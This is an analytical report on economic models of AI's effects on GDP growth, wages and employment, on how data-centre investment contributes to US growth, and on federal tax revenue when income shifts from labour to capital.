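In nine alternative simulations, the GDP gain ranges from 18.3% to 45.9%. It depends most on the assumption about how AI's benefits vary between tasks. Lennox and Dixon took the share of tasks AI can do or assist from ratings published by the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia. The ratings don't measure how much AI helps, so Lennox and Dixon assumed a statistical distribution of benefits. A lower value of the distribution's shape parameter means that more tasks have very large benefits.

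The middle columns below are calculated from that distribution for an occupation with an average rating, assuming AI services cost nothing and cannot replace the worker. The last two columns come from the full model.

| Shape parameter | Average gain on tasks where AI helps | Tasks where AI at least doubles output | Tasks assisted | Tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 0.8% | 42.5% | 6.5% |
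| 5 (main simulation) | 32% | 3% | 46.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 66% | 12% | 48.4% | 11.7% |

Lowering the value from 7 to 3 more than doubles the GDP gain, although the number of tasks that use AI rises much less. The 32% in the main simulation is close to the OECD's 30%. The experiments that the OECD economists converted to extra output average 41% to 57%, which would favour a value between 3 and 5 and a larger GDP gain. But Acemoglu's objection, that the experiments tested tasks that suit AI, applies here too.

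The other influential assumption is how much the tasks AI can automate overlap with those in which it helps workers most. When the overlap is strong, firms usually use AI to help workers with those tasks, and automation falls from 9.1% of tasks to 4.9%. The GDP gain also shrinks, because a second way to use AI adds little when both suit the same tasks. When the overlap is weak, automation rises to 12.5% of tasks. The overlap also affects which occupations lose jobs, whereas the shape parameter mostly makes all the changes larger or smaller.

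### Borrowed numbers and full employment

Critics object that modellers take many of these models' parameters from other studies or choose them for convenience. The OECD economists use elasticities from the literature, and Lennox and Dixon use the same elasticity between domestic and imported versions of every product, though they acknowledge that real values vary widely. They also say there is little evidence for their assumptions about the distribution of gains. Language models rated the tasks, and nobody has systematically checked those ratings against how firms use AI.

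The modellers vary some parameters to test how much they matter. Varying the elasticities between tasks, and between tasks and other capital, from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the Australian GDP gain by only 2.6 points, which is good evidence that these elasticities matter little. It is weaker evidence about the other parameters, because every simulation uses the same elasticity between consumer products and the same assumption about how easily workers change occupations.

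The other common objection is that these models assume full employment. The OECD economists hold the share of the population in work constant, and the Australian model has no unemployment. Lennox and Dixon reply that fixing the workforce is common in models of this kind and lets them focus on how work is reallocated in the long run. The assumption probably has a limited effect on their GDP figure. If one in ten of the 4.7 million displaced workers never found another job, employment would be 2.7% lower, and the GDP gain would be about 26% instead of 29.8%. The assumption matters far more for public budgets, because 470,000 people would pay less tax and many would claim benefits.

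Capital supply could be a bigger problem for the GDP estimate. Lennox and Dixon assume that the return on capital stays fixed while Australians save much more, but they acknowledge that global saving might not rise enough to support that much investment. About two thirds of the GDP gain comes from added capital, so a shortage of saving would reduce the gain substantially. The estimate could instead be too low, because the model leaves out new kinds of work and any effect of AI on the pace of invention. Lennox and Dixon say these omitted effects could eventually outweigh everything the model includes.

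## Scenarios in which AI raises growth to 15% a year

Lennox and Dixon use a task model to estimate AI's effect over about two decades, assuming everyone is employed. Korinek and colleagues use a similar model for the years up to 2030, but also include unemployment and research. In their extreme scenario, US output grows by 15% a year.

Anthropic's institute published the paper in September 2026, and some of the inputs come from records of how people use the company's AI, Claude. According to the public version, *What will our economic future look like?*, economists including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Moll commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

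### Tasks, job searches and ideas

The model divides US workers into two groups and assumes that AI affects only the tasks of the 62% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). Five assumptions describe AI at any date: the share of these workers' tasks it can affect, how often people use it on those tasks, the cost it saves, how much of its work it does alone rather than helping a person, and how many new tasks for people appear for each task automated. Multiplying the first three by the labour share gives the TFP gain, as in Acemoglu's formula. The other two have little effect on TFP but help determine how much income moves from workers to owners of capital.

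As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers. Pay in those jobs would have to fall to keep everyone employed, but it falls only halfway to that level in a year, so firms lay people off. Those workers can look for cognitive or non-cognitive jobs. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job switch between the two groups. From this, Korinek and colleagues infer that searching in the other group is 17% as effective as searching in one's own. They lower the figure to 4% in the extreme scenario, because many people would be searching at once for jobs that other employers had not yet created.

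In the model, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, and new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. A permanent 10% rise in research spending eventually increases that stock by about 3.5%. New ideas do not make AI more capable, because the scenarios set AI's progress by assumption.

### The three scenarios

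All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can affect 14% of workers' tasks, and people use it on 10% of those, so it is involved in 1.4% of the work. The table gives the assumptions for the start of 2030.

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each task done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
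| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The results for the same date are as follows. GDP, TFP and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
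| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wage, cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage, other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth and would be hard to see in national statistics. Growth in the substantial scenario exceeds the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work, and cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth. Wages rise sharply in other jobs because workers there are scarce.

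Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Some reviewers considered it a thought experiment rather than a scenario, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. A survey of 10,980 US adults gives some idea of what the public expects. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers about AI into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030.

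### From a 13% productivity gain to 15% growth

MIT Stone Center spreads the extreme scenario's TFP gain over the six years from 2024 and gets an average of 2.1 percentage points a year. The average is low for a scenario with 15% growth because about half of the gain comes in the last year, when TFP rises by 7.3%. The gain comes late because AI use follows an S-shaped curve and the saving on each task keeps growing. By the paper's equations, AI does or assists with 7% of workers' tasks at the start of 2028, 17% a year later and 30% at the start of 2030.

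Most of the remaining growth comes from capital. Automating a task requires buying a machine, even if the machine saves little. The capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital's share of income averages about 47% over the period, so the added capital raises output by about 23%. Higher unemployment lowers output by about 5%. Multiplying 1.134 by 1.23 and 0.95 gives 1.33, close to the 32% gain in the full model. In the final year, TFP provides 7.3 points of the 15.4, and capital, less the effect of lost jobs, provides roughly the other 8.

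Innovation adds almost nothing by 2030. Research spending is a third higher because GDP is a third higher. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but that takes decades, and the increase by 2030 is only 0.6%.

The paper stops at 2030, partly because it leaves out advances in robotics. Its curves suggest that the surge would be short without those advances. If the curves continued to 2032, AI would reach a further 12% of workers' tasks in 2030, 9% in 2031 and 5% in 2032, as fewer cognitive tasks remained.

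### Checks on capital and wages

In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return that owners receive. Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with other values for this response.

| Growth in capital per 1% rise in return | GDP | Capital stock | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | +33.5% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +32.4% | +56.3% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
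| 6% | +37.2% | +67.1% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +82.2% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

As in the invented economy, scarce capital turns a wage gain into a loss. It also makes a smaller AI boom much worse for workers. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI progress with the extreme scenario's automation, new tasks and job searches, and with the scarcest capital in the table. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but workers' total pay falls by 4.3% of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the GDP gain.

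The value of 3 is probably on the high side. It is half the estimate from a study of how much wealth households build up over decades, but Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors finance in a world market and build in a year or two.

Capital in the model is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so increasing it by 56% means adding nearly two years of GDP. Firms would have to add almost all of that between mid-2026 and 2030, which would take roughly half of the country's output over that period, on top of ordinary investment. The model does not specify how much of the money would come from abroad. It also leaves out the effect of expected growth on saving. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, and Korinek and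 colleagues say that including this effect could raise the return on capital substantially.

The assumption about wages mainly determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. If pay adjusts at once, it ends up 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay closes 10% of the gap to its fully adjusted level each year, it ends up 2.8% higher than without AI, and 24% are unemployed. The GDP gain is 36.6% with flexible pay and 29.2% with very rigid pay, a much smaller difference than the assumption about capital supply makes.

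### Epoch AI's GATE model

Korinek and colleagues assume a rate of AI improvement. In GATE, a model of the world economy that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, the rate depends on investment. Spending on chips and algorithms creates more AI labour, which automates more tasks and raises output, and the world can invest part of the extra output in more AI.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of tasks. The model's standard settings produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

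Potlogea and Ho then add three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot move to other tasks at all. Even with all three, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. They conclude that it is hard to justify confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

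The weakest part of GATE is its estimate of the best level of AI investment for 2025, which is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Accounting for the obstacles facing developers and investors lowers the estimate to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little, but they can't identify the main reason for the gap. The gap could equally mean that the model makes automation too easy. GATE leaves out the time firms take to adopt technology, the robots that physical work would need, and market power. It also leaves out TFP growth, which would make the surge larger.

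### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas do not dispute that AI will become extremely capable, or that double-digit growth is possible in theory. Normally, each machine a firm adds to a fixed workforce is worth less than the last, because workers become the scarce input. If machines can do the workers' tasks, that limit weakens or disappears. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would nevertheless need five things to happen together:

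- AI automates the whole economy quickly.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- The output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

Their dispute with AI companies is therefore mostly about economics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found the same among surveyed experts, who disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about when it would arrive.

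Growth can surge briefly to 15% in the two models without all five. In the extreme scenario, it does so even though AI does no physical work, is involved in 30% of workers' tasks, and adds almost nothing through innovation. Fast adoption is harder to do without. Use of AI on the tasks it can affect has to rise from 10% to 60% in three and a half years. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and Arnon based his adoption path on technologies that took ten years to reach 40 to 50% of workers.

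Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4 to 5% growth is close to the substantial scenario, in which growth averages about 4% from mid-2026 and reaches 5.4%, so the baseline is not sceptical.

### Bottleneck tasks

The most important of the five assumptions is that spending on automated work stays high. If AI makes an architect's drawings free, bricklayers still have to build the house. How much such bottlenecks limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

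Economists who expect slow growth usually choose a low elasticity. Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic paper, and Christopher Tonetti used the history of US automation to estimate in January 2026 that faster automation would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They attribute the small gains to "weak links", the tasks that people still do and that hold back everything else. According to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical essay, Jones and Tonetti's elasticity is 0.2, which explains almost all of the slow growth. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and GATE's setting corresponds to about 0.61.

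The bottleneck puts a ceiling on the total gain. If AI does a share s of workers' tasks at no cost, nothing else improves and the return on capital stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity and is below one. The table applies this formula. The last two columns show how much of workers' tasks AI must do for free to sustain a given growth rate for 15 years, if growth would otherwise be 2%.

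| Elasticity | Source | Maximum output if AI does 30% of tasks | Tasks needed for 4.7% growth | Tasks needed for 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.6 times | 27% | 76% |
| 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues | 2.0 times | 18% | 59% |
| 0.61 | GATE | 2.5 times | 14% | 51% |
| 0.9 | illustration | 35 times | 4% | 16% |

AI could raise growth to 4.7% a year, which would double the economy in 15 years, at any of these elasticities. Sustaining 15% a year for 15 years would require AI to do far more. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would have to do almost all cognitive work, which makes up 62% of workers' tasks, for free. At 0.2, it would also have to do a good deal of physical work.

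The elasticity matters much less for a surge that lasts only a few years. Korinek and colleagues never vary it, but their published equations can be solved with other values. Without innovation, and if displaced workers found new jobs at once, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 41% higher in 2030 at an elasticity of 0.2, 43% higher at 0.5 and 48% higher at 0.9. The differences are small because AI makes its tasks only 55% cheaper by then, which leaves the economy far from the ceiling. A low elasticity would reduce GDP by more if workers changed jobs slowly, as in the OECD calculation.

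*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes the best argument for rapid growth. It accepts that the slowest task determines growth in the long run, but argues that partial automation could first bring decades of double-digit growth. The formula allows for that, but 10% growth for 20 years would require AI to do 53% of workers' tasks for free if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and 70% if it is 0.2.

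Another answer is that bottlenecks do not stay fixed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2025) objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks alike, whereas firms would have strong incentives to improve whichever task was holding them back and to look for substitutes for that task's output. Recorded music is one such substitute, since it lets one performance reach millions of listeners. But Coey concedes that software is unlikely to replace houses. The possible bottlenecks Moll and Imas list include messy jobs, services in which customers value the relationship with a person, and scarce physical inputs. Better AI could remove the first kind, but it would not create more land, and some customers may always prefer a person.

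### Buyers and investors

In the extreme scenario, the whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher than without AI. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses an old worry, which the writer Martin Ford has also raised, that demand in such an economy could fall short because the people who lose their wages also buy the products. Korinek and colleagues leave this possibility out, so they cannot use their model to test the assumption that the output will be sold.

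Within the model, however, the greater difficulty is finding enough savings. Owners of capital could buy the extra output as new machines, but the scenario needs them to do so on a huge scale. Moll and Imas doubt that firms would invest that much. This is a serious objection to the extreme scenario and an even stronger one to GATE, which needs investment equal to a quarter of world output.

### AI that improves research

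The largest growth forecasts depend on research raising productivity. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that economies normally cannot add workers as fast as they add machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, more spending can increase every input. Doubling all the inputs then more than doubles output, because some of them go into research, which makes the others more productive.

Korinek and colleagues get a small effect because, in their model, physical tasks still hold back research and a discovery in 2028 does not make AI better in 2029. They consider their result a lower bound, and more than one reviewer told them they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek also co-authored a separate 2026 paper in which research does drive explosive growth.

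Self-improving AI can still affect the extreme scenario, but only through the assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how much it saves. The model shows what would happen to the economy if AI improved that fast, but provides no evidence on whether it will.

### The bet

Moll, though not Imas, has bet money on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so they expect to gain only if they think their chance of winning is above 20%.

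The extreme scenario would narrowly win the bet for those betting against Moll. Korinek and colleagues measure growth as a change in logarithms, and their 15.4% is 16.7% in ordinary terms, or about 16% per person. Moll and Imas consider any double-digit growth extremely unlikely, but the bet's threshold is well above 10%. If the economy grew by 12% a year until 2033, Moll would win the bet even though his forecast had been wrong.

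## How much of current growth comes from building data centres

The AI estimates so far concern what happens to output when people use the technology. Building the data centres that run it affects output sooner, because construction and equipment count towards GDP when firms install them. In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated from the national accounts that investment in information technology accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. In November 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) instead compared the economy with a simulated one that has no boom, and estimated that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

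### The size of the spending

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes a surge in spending on data centres and the chips inside them. According to a summary of the paper by the Chinese news site JRJ, plans for new data centres exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's neutral scenario, the projects that companies had announced by May 2026 bring spending to an annual rate of more than $880 billion, or over 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027.

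Projections over longer periods are larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railway and electrification booms. Shortages may delay much of it. Some gas turbines, which data centres need for electricity, now take more than five years to arrive, up from two.

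### Contributions to growth

The national accounts measure GDP as consumption plus investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate, so a category that is 4% of GDP and grows by 10% contributes 0.4 percentage points. The contributions of all categories add up to GDP growth.

Furman's 92% is the share of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 that came from investment in information processing equipment and software. These two categories made up about 4% of GDP, but investment in them was growing at an annual rate of more than 30%, so they contributed about 1.5 points of the economy's annual growth rate of about 1.6%. The rest of the economy contributed the remaining 0.1 points. Fortune (2025) made the much stronger claim that growth "would have been" 0.1% without the technology categories.

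The financial blog MishTalk made a similar calculation for the first quarter of 2026. AI-related spending contributed 1.52 points to growth of 2.0%, or 76%. The blog also calculated that the same 1.52 points equal 95% of the growth in final sales, which exclude changes in inventories, but only 54% of the growth in what Americans bought, because that total includes imports and grew faster.

### Why a contribution is not an effect

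In an invented example, an economy produces 1,000. The next year its firms spend 15 more on data centres, including 10 on imported chips. Some of the electricians who work on the data centres would otherwise have built houses, so housebuilding falls by 3. Everything else grows by 18. Output rises by 15 − 10 − 3 + 18 = 20, or 2%.

Data centre spending rose by 15 and output by 20, so the accounting share is 75%. But without the data centres, housebuilding would not have fallen and output would still have risen by 18, so they added only 2, a tenth of growth. By the same accounting, everything other than data centres, housing and imports accounts for 90% of growth. The two shares add up to 165% because imports and housing make negative contributions, which bring the total back to 100%.

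The national accounts don't estimate what would have happened without AI. Treating the contribution of AI-related spending to GDP growth as AI's effect therefore assumes that this spending would otherwise not have grown and that nothing else would have changed. The first assumption is wrong because firms were buying more computers and software every year before ChatGPT. S&P Global instead compares spending with its 2011–2022 trend, and finds that GDP was about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if spending had followed that trend.

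The result also depends on which categories analysts choose. The accounts have no line for AI, so analysts use broad categories that include ordinary office computers and software. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, therefore publishes several versions of the calculation, and admits that attributing all the growth in a category to AI is probably too aggressive.

### Imported chips and equipment

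GDP counts only domestic production, so when a firm pays $100 for a server and $90 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $90, and GDP rises by $10.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) make this correction in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff analysis. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract the effect of net imports of computers and parts. The trade figures do not separate out laptops for households, so the economists scale the imports down using the share of capital goods in trade in capital and consumer goods.

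Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI's net contribution to US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.73 percentage points, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the figures from an earlier release of the same data.

| Calculation for the first quarter of 2026 | AI-related contribution (points) | GDP growth | Share of growth |
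|---|---|---|---|
| MishTalk | 1.52 | 2.0% | 76% |
| Soto and colleagues, before subtracting imports | 1.18 | 2.1% | 56% |
| Soto and colleagues, after imports, earlier data | 0.63 | 1.6% | 39% |
| Soto and colleagues, after imports, later data | 0.73 | 2.1% | 35% |

Even the corrected share swings from quarter to quarter, since chip shipments can be large in one quarter and small in the next. It also depends on which revision of GDP the analyst uses.

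Economists disagree about how much of the spending on data centres goes abroad. Furman assumes 75%, based on import shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. Carollo and colleagues estimate about half. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that IT equipment accounts for roughly two thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus, and buildings and power for the other third. Applying Furman's rates of 90% and 10% to that split gives an import share of about 63%. Between 25 and 50 cents of each dollar therefore stays in the domestic economy, so the estimated effect on GDP can differ by a factor of two depending on the import share used.

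### Workers and funds drawn from other uses

The domestic part also overstates the gain if the workers and money would otherwise have been used elsewhere. In August 2025, *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025) reported a warning from Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research that the rush to build data centres could slow other sectors. Later data are consistent with that. Furman notes that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of commercial and public buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22%. A Federal Reserve text of May 2026 noted that wages in specialist building trades had picked up, which suggests that builders are competing for the same workers.

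According to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. That share would have risen if AI investment had simply been added to everything else. But displacement by AI is only part of the explanation, because interest rates were already high as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, and high rates reduce housebuilding regardless of data centre construction. The data do not separate the two causes.

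Displacement also depends on how many workers are idle. When the economy has spare workers, a new data centre employs people who would otherwise have had no job. Furman points out that this boom began when the Federal Reserve already considered the economy to be at full employment, which meant much of the labour for data centres had to come from other projects.

### Prices and interest rates

When demand rises in an economy without spare capacity, part of the increase goes into higher prices. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of memory chips and other data centre inputs have risen enough to raise overall inflation. According to JRJ's summary, consumer prices for video, audio and computer equipment and related media rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. Since January 2025, inflation in the consumer categories most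 exposed to data centre demand has been about 5 percentage points higher than in the category with median exposure.

Part of that increase may be measurement error. The Richmond Fed explains that the consumer price index for software does not adjust for quality, so when a publisher adds AI features and charges more, statisticians may record the whole increase as inflation. The software category also included blank storage devices such as flash drives, which became more expensive as data centres bought up memory. Storage may account for about a quarter of the category's price rise between November 2025 and March 2026, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis is removing it.

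The Federal Reserve normally ignores price rises that it expects to be brief, such as the effect of a new tariff. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that AI's effect could last longer because companies plan to keep building for years. *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by October 2026 officials were increasingly treating the boom as a lasting source of inflation, and markets were pricing in a possible rate rise in December. Higher rates reduce spending outside AI, much as they offset part of the growth from the 2025 tax law. Furman noted in 2025, about his own 92% figure, that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom.

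### Furman's simulation

Furman estimated all these responses together with FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data.

He raised investment in the model by the amount by which spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that the Federal Reserve would adjust interest rates gradually in response to inflation and to the gap between actual and sustainable output.

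| Step in the calculation | Percentage of GDP, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| All spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment | about 2.5 |
| Spending above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3 |
| Part of that spending on domestic production | about 0.3 |
| Increase in GDP after households, firms and the Federal Reserve respond | about 0.3 |
| Increase in GDP including the effect of higher AI share prices | about 0.6 |

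Imports account for most of the reduction. The third and fourth rows are almost equal, which implies that the other responses roughly cancel out. Spending by people who earn money from the build-out raises output, but higher interest rates reduce other spending by about as much. The build-out alone lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

These are effects on the level of GDP after more than two years. An increase of 0.3% since mid-2024 amounts to a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, or about a fifteenth of total growth if the economy grew by 2% a year. If the import share were 50%, as Carollo and colleagues estimate, domestic production would account for 0.65% of GDP rather than 0.3%, and the effect on GDP would be about twice as large, provided the other responses still cancelled out. Furman thinks the estimate is more likely to be too high, because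 trade data suggest that the import share could be above 75%.

### The stock market

In Furman's simulation, adding the rise in AI-related share prices doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 points. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and their shareholders spend part of the gain. McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth, which adds spending worth between 0.5% and 1% of GDP. His range is higher than the 0.3 points of GDP that share prices add in Furman's simulation, but it covers the whole market's gain and does not allow for imports or interest rates.

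Other economists also find that share prices matter. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks they support spending more than AI investment does, and doubts that the investment alone kept the United States out of recession in 2025. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed nearly a fifth of the 2.2% growth to AI investment, and about a third to investment and share prices together (Edwards, 2026, *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*). Share price gains reflect the profits that investors expect from AI, so only the 0.3% is an effect of building data centres.

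### What the simulation leaves out

Furman's simulation excludes any productivity gain from using AI or from the new data centres, so it measures the demand that the boom creates. It has no bearing on the disagreement between Acemoglu, on one side, and Aghion and Bunel, on the other, about what AI will eventually add to output. Furman believes a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs of it debatable. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on productivity and jobs so far.

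In the simulation, people also base their expectations on past patterns, so nobody borrows or spends more today because they expect AI to make them rich. McKay doubts that many real households do this, apart from those whose shares have risen. Furman calls his result "just one model, not the definitive truth" and thinks a full answer should combine several methods. He still prefers it to most other figures because its parts are at least consistent with one another.

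### When spending stops rising

Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. Morgan Stanley projects, according to JRJ's summary, that the large cloud companies will raise their capital spending from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. The increase would be about $710 billion in 2027 but only $110 billion in 2028, so the contribution to growth would shrink by more than four fifths even though spending would reach a record.

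Furman's simulation has the same property. If spending above trend levels off at 1.6% of GDP, which he expects it to reach by the end of 2026, GDP is about 0.45% higher at the end of 2028 than it would otherwise be, and the gap then stops growing. If spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, GDP is about 0.7% higher by then. If the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth in the model is about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession.

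## Federal revenue when income shifts from wages to capital

Building data centres has so far raised US output by less than 1%. Using them to do people's work could affect public finances much more, because the federal government collects a larger share of wages than of profits. Two estimates from summer 2026 seem to disagree about the effect on revenue. Price and Suresh conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable to AI that replaces workers. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimate that rapid AI growth would raise revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. Most of the difference depends on whether displaced workers are assumed to go on to produce something else.

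### How much revenue comes from labour

Individual income and payroll taxes supply 84% of federal revenue. Price and Suresh describe both as taxes on labour income, but this is true only of payroll taxes. People also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest, capital gains and the profits of businesses that are exempt from corporate tax.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates labour income from capital income. Payroll taxes supply about 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, and roughly a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. Labour's share of federal revenue is therefore 36 + 0.8 × 49, or about 75%. This share includes tax on pensions, which retired people would still receive if AI took over jobs. A follow-up brief, RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), gives a figure of about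 two thirds.

The Yale figures imply that federal revenue in 2030 would be about $6.5 trillion without the AI boom. A 10% fall in labour income, with nothing else changed, would reduce revenue by $550 billion a year if labour supplied 84% of it, $490 billion if it supplied 75%, and $440 billion if it supplied two thirds.

Which workers lose their jobs may matter more. If the tenth of workers displaced earned twice the average wage, they would account for 20% of all pay and more than 20% of the income tax on wages, because tax rates rise with income. The RAND brief projects that AI will displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest.

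### Tax rates on wages and profits

The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, while companies pay 21% on their profits and shareholders pay at most 23.8% on long-term capital gains, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* points out. For top earners, though, the total tax on wages is close to the total tax on profits paid out as dividends. The tax on an extra $100 of a top earner's salary is about $41, including Medicare tax. On $100 of profit, the company pays $21, and if it pays out the other $79 as a dividend, a shareholder in the top bracket pays another $18.80, for a total of $39.80.

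Few profits are taxed in full at both the corporate and shareholder levels, because retirement accounts and charitable endowments own much of the country's capital, and shareholders who never sell pay no tax on their gains. If only a quarter of that dividend went to people who paid the full 23.8%, and the rest went untaxed, the total tax on $100 of profit would be $25.70.

Deductions reduce the tax further. Under the 2025 tax law, firms can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, so a company that earns $100 million and spends it all on chips has no taxable profit that year. With full expensing, the tax rate cancels out of the user cost formula that the Council of Economic Advisers uses. An investment that earns only the normal return bears no corporate tax in present value over its life, and the government collects only on returns above that.

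Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, and labour received 57% of income in 2023, according to *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. If three quarters of revenue comes from labour, the average federal rate on labour income is 0.75 × 17 ÷ 57, or 22%. The remaining quarter is about 10% of capital income, but this overestimates the rate on capital because that quarter also includes customs duties and taxes on goods such as petrol.

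Price and Suresh find that corporate tax rates would need to roughly double to match the rates on labour. The average rate on capital is about half the rate on labour, and doubling the 21% corporate rate would give 42%, close to a top earner's marginal tax rate on salary.

### RAND's four combinations

Price and Suresh consider whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI's owners charge monopoly prices or competition pushes the price down to about the cost of running the AI. They apply the four combinations of these outcomes to a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labour, and to a transition in which it displaces 10% of the workforce.

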